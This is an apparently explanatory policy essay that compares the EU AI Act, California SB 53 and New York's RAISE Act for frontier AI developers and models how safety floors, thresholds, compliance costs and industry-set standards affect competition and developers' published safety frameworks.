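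The table covers the duties of the largest developers. The details for California and New York come from the texts of the laws, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
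| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it, register, pay fees |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
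| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Kind of floor | Procedure, with a loosely defined floor on safety | Procedure and disclosure | Procedure and disclosure |

In Europe, developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply.

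Under the code, developers are to define levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, and hold back any model whose risks are not. This is mainly a floor on procedure, because each developer proposes its own definition of acceptable risk. But the Commission can reject a developer's measures as inadequate or order the developer to withdraw a model, so its decisions could turn the vague duty to reduce risk into a safety floor.

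SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in a framework how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't require any particular level of protection. It requires a developer to follow its own framework, so a developer that promised little could comply easily.

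SB 53 is mostly a disclosure rule for smaller developers with a model above the computing threshold. They must publish basic information, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The civil penalties in the table apply only to large developers.

New York's law is similar, but large developers must also register every two years to operate a frontier model in the state, and must share the cost of the office that oversees them. The requirement resembles a licence, except that developers register their ownership and contact details, not safety information. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November. Failing to register costs $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General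 Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

### How New York lost a safety floor, and what may replace it

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was an imprecise safety floor. The amended law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, does not include it.

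Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the earlier bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to competing pressure from the technology industry and the bill's sponsors, who wanted stronger rules. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

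California's law also became weaker after industry lobbying, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). But companies disagreed about the bill. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Anthropic among its supporters and several industry groups among its opponents.

Some states are moving beyond disclosure. A law that Illinois adopted in July 2026 requires yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Requiring audits sets a stronger floor on procedure than requiring disclosure alone, but a developer can still satisfy an auditor by following a weak safety plan.

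In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an order asking experts to consider independent audits and a way to shut models down. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order does not yet require a shutoff. On 18 November, the state released its next steps towards mandatory safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

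The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would go further by requiring developers' frameworks to meet minimum standards that prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The state would have until July 2028 to write the standards and would then review them every year.

These plans face federal opposition. A December 2025 order by President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) quotes a White House official who warned that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American companies.

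### Why stricter rules for large developers can help newcomers

A rule that covers only large developers can help newcomers enter the market, whereas a floor that covers everyone can keep them out, as in Ronnen's market. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models a market where an established developer must meet a stricter safety requirement than a newcomer, and customers choose whichever AI model performs better.

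Both developers train their models on examples. They can label each example with the most useful answer or the safest one, and these answers sometimes differ. The established developer has to label more examples with the safest answer, which makes its model less useful. The newcomer can concentrate on usefulness and catch up with less data.

Suppose the established developer has unlimited data but must label 20 percent of its examples with the safest answer. If a model trained only on the safest answers has a performance error of 1, this developer's error cannot fall below 0.2², or 0.04. A newcomer that ignores safety has an error of roughly *N*^(−0.34), where *N* is its number of examples, so it needs about 13,000 examples to catch up. If the established developer must label only 10 percent for safety, its minimum error is 0.01 and the newcomer needs about 760,000 examples. These totals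 are only illustrative because the formula leaves out a constant, but the newcomer needs about 59 times as much data under the 10 percent requirement as under the 20 percent one.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also model an established developer with limited data. When its dataset is small, increasing it tenfold also increases the amount of data the newcomer needs tenfold. When the dataset is larger, the same increase multiplies the amount the newcomer needs by only about 5.6. Eventually, the safety requirement limits the established developer so much that adding data makes no lasting difference to how much the newcomer needs.

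The newcomer's advantage shrinks if it also faces a safety requirement, and disappears if both developers face the same one. When the established developer has unlimited data, halving the gap between the best performance each could achieve means the newcomer needs about 8 times as much data, or about 15 times as much if the gap is already small.

The result depends on safety making a model less useful. A filter that refuses 0.05 percent of real queries gives a newcomer little advantage. The three laws mostly require staff time and documents, so their direct effect on performance is probably small. The effect on entry would matter more if California or New York adopted a strict safety floor for large developers only. Even then, a newcomer would need computing power and customers as well as data, and the study does not examine whether the newcomer would survive after entering.

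### A floor for everyone or only for large firms

Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that easier entry can cause a race to the bottom, because newcomers compete by being less safe. Customers may then leave the developers that a safety floor covers.

Suppose people use AI models 100 million times a month. A large developer handles 90 million of these uses, which cause 10 units of harm per million. A small developer handles the other 10 million, which cause 20 units per million, so total harm is 1,100 units. A safety floor that applies only to the large developer cuts its harm to 6 units per million uses. Total harm falls to 740 units if nobody switches, but every million uses that move to the small developer add 14. If more than about 26 million move, total harm is higher than before the floor.

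If the floor also covered the small developer and cut its harm to 6, total harm would be 600 no matter how many customers switched. But the floor might be high enough to drive the small developer out of the market. Exempting the small developer keeps it in business but leaves its model unsafe.

Exempting smaller developers can also make a floor useless. In Ronnen's market, the larger developer already exceeds a mild floor, so a rule covering only that developer would change nothing. Such a rule would work better in Kuhn's market, where the less safe seller earns more. A revenue threshold makes sense only if the largest developers are the ones whose models need to become safer.

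Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argues for one enforceable safety minimum for all companies, with market rewards for those that exceed it. The case for a minimum that covers all companies is strongest for catastrophic harm. A person planning a biological attack can choose the least protected model capable enough to help, so strict safeguards at the largest companies may achieve little if a smaller company offers an equally capable model without them.

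The computing threshold partly addresses this problem, because a model trained with little computation is usually less capable. But better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation each year. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may become dangerous enough to need new legislation. California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the thresholds, starting by 1 January 2027.

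Revenue is a weaker guide to danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors could train a very capable model before selling anything, and the two state laws would exempt it from publishing a safety framework. An earlier version of New York's law defined large developers by their spending on computation, so it would have covered such a company. The EU law has no revenue threshold, so it doesn't have this gap.

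A sharp threshold can also discourage growth. Suppose a developer with revenue of $490 million could add $20 million in sales and make $6 million in profit on them. If crossing the threshold adds $8 million in compliance costs, the developer does better that year by staying below it. A fast-growing AI company is unlikely to turn away customers for this reason, but one whose revenue has levelled off might.

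### What compliance costs

There are few estimates of what the largest developers' duties cost. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that, under the AI Act's planned rules for high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants, a new quality management system would cost 193,000 to 330,000 euros, plus about 71,000 euros a year. These figures show only what the paperwork might cost. They don't cover testing whether a frontier model could help with biological weapons, which can cost much more.

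The same compliance cost is a heavier burden for a smaller developer. If a developer needed 20 extra employees to assess risks, write reports and deal with regulators, at $400,000 each per year, the total of $8 million would be 1.6 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but 0.016 percent for one that earns $50 billion. New York's fees would add to this, and they would take a larger share of revenue from smaller covered developers if the state divided the bill equally.

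The state laws probably add less cost for the leading companies than for others. According to the findings in SB 53, major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A company that already tests its models and publishes the results has little to add, while one that does neither must build a safety team. Most of the burden therefore falls on developers that had been doing less, as it does under a required minimum level of safety.

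The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the highest fine for one violation in California is $1 million, or 0.002 percent of revenue, while the highest European fine is $1.5 billion, or 3 percent. If releasing a model a month early would earn the developer $50 million, one $1 million fine would not deter it, though several violations, bad publicity or lawsuits might. The state laws therefore rely heavily on developers caring about their reputations.

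### Standards that follow industry practice

Since legislators know less about AI safety than developers do, their rules often refer to developers' existing practices. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", the European code refers to the "state of the art", and the New York bill would have regulators consider best practices when they set minimum standards. Such a standard can keep up with new methods, but developers can also influence it by changing their practices.

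Japan's Top Runner programme takes the most efficient appliance on sale and requires all manufacturers to reach that level by a later date. A manufacturer that improves its best product therefore raises the standard that its rivals, and possibly its own cheaper products, must later meet. The higher standard narrows the manufacturer's lead and increases price competition.

We can calculate the effect in the earlier market where safety has a per-use cost, everybody buys, and tastes for safety run from 2 to 3. Two developers choose their safety levels in each of two periods, and they value second-period profit 90 percent as much as first-period profit. The regulator announces that the second period's floor will equal either the average or the highest safety level on sale in the first.

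| | No rule | Floor at earlier average | Floor at earlier maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in first period | 0.88 and 1.63 | 0.87 and 1.39 | 0.79 and 1.36 |
| Safety in second period | 0.88 and 1.63 | 1.13 and 1.71 | 1.36 and 1.79 |
| Average safety in use, first period | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| Average safety in use, second period | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.48 |
| Consumer surplus, first period | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.24 |
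| Consumer surplus, second period | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| Welfare, first period | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| Welfare, second period | 1.52 | 1.54 | 1.52 |

Under both rules, the leader makes its model less safe at first because it wants a weaker floor later. Buyers still gain in the first period, since the models become more alike and prices fall by more than the lost safety is worth to them. In the second period, the floor makes both models safer than they would have been without a rule.

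The average is the better benchmark here. The maximum produces a floor so strict that it slightly lowers welfare in the second period. Using the maximum would lower welfare more if developers cared less about future profits, because the leader would then hold back less on safety and the floor would be even stricter.

The early fall in safety is worse when outsiders bear the harm, because they suffer more in the first period and don't benefit from the lower prices. Less harm in the second period may make up for this if the harm consists of frequent small accidents, but not if it is an irreversible catastrophe. A regulator could avoid the problem by basing the standard on safety levels from before it announced the rule, though it would soon be out of date for AI.

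With three or more developers, each has less influence on the average, so each has less reason to lower its safety. But the welfare gain is less certain, because even an ordinary floor lowers welfare in some markets with three sellers.

### Innovation and early commitments

Maxwell's 1998 finding that floors can weaken innovation is especially relevant to a "state of the art" standard, which becomes stricter after each advance. Suppose the leader in Ronnen's market can pay 0.02 for research that halves the cost of every safety level, and its rival can copy the method for free. Once safety becomes cheaper, the regulator may keep the floor at 0.09 or double it.

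| | No rule | Floor stays at 0.09 | Floor rises from 0.09 to 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's profit without the research | 0.0244 | 0.0171 | 0.0171 |
| Leader's profit with it, before paying for it | 0.0489 | 0.0489 | 0.0343 |
| Gain from the research | 0.0244 | 0.0317 | 0.0171 |

The leader pays for the research if there is no rule or the floor will stay unchanged, but not if the regulator plans to raise the floor. With an unchanged floor, the research is particularly valuable because after it the rival would choose safety above 0.09 anyway, so the floor would no longer narrow the gap. If the regulator plans to raise the floor, welfare stays at 0.074, compared with 0.118 after the research with no rule. Welfare would be highest, at 0.127, if the leader did the research and the floor then rose, but the leader would lose money by paying for it.

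A regulator could promise to wait several years before raising the standard, or governments could pay for safety research themselves. The disincentive could also reverse if rivals cannot copy the new method. The leader would then welcome a standard its rivals could not afford to meet, because it would earn more as a monopolist.

A leader can also weaken a standard by committing to a safety level before the regulator acts, as Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell found in 2000. In Ronnen's model, if the leader chooses its safety level after the regulator sets the floor, the best floor is about 0.096 and the leader chooses 0.264. If the leader can commit first, its most profitable choice is 0.243. Its rival is then closer to it at any given floor and would leave the market at a lower floor than before, so the regulator has to reduce the floor to 0.094. The leader's profit rises by only about 1 percent, but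 welfare falls from 0.074 to 0.071, which removes more than half of the welfare the floor would have added.

Leading developers had a similar influence on the form of the state laws, which require the kind of framework those developers already had. This does not show that the companies published their frameworks to prevent stricter laws. But their example gave legislators a standard that the companies could already meet, as a ready alternative to a numerical floor.

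### How developers revised their own frameworks

Developers loosened some parts of these frameworks and tightened others in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the main risks in its framework and said that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protection. In May, Anthropic excluded some insider attacks from its security standard, days before it first applied that standard to a model. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks that it tracks and paid more attention to models that might resist human control.

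The largest retreat was Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause. Less than two months earlier, SB 53 had taken effect, making it illegal for a developer to break its published framework. Such a law gives developers a reason to promise less. If a developer's models usually refuse between 980 and 995 of 1,000 dangerous requests, promising 990 refusals could lead to a violation, and the developer can avoid that risk by promising 950.

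The timing fits the prediction that developers weaken their practices when those practices may become binding, but it's weak evidence. Competition, the reason Anthropic gave, could cause the same weakening without any law. Google DeepMind's additions also don't fit the simple claim that regulation makes every developer promise less.

A developer can weaken a promise in its framework and keep its safeguards, or keep the promise and test less carefully, so a change in a framework is not the same as a change in safety. To separate the effect of the law from that of competition, researchers could compare revisions by developers just above and just below the revenue threshold, and test their models before and after each revision. SB 53 makes part of this easier by requiring large developers to publish any important change to their frameworks, and the reason for it, within 30 days.
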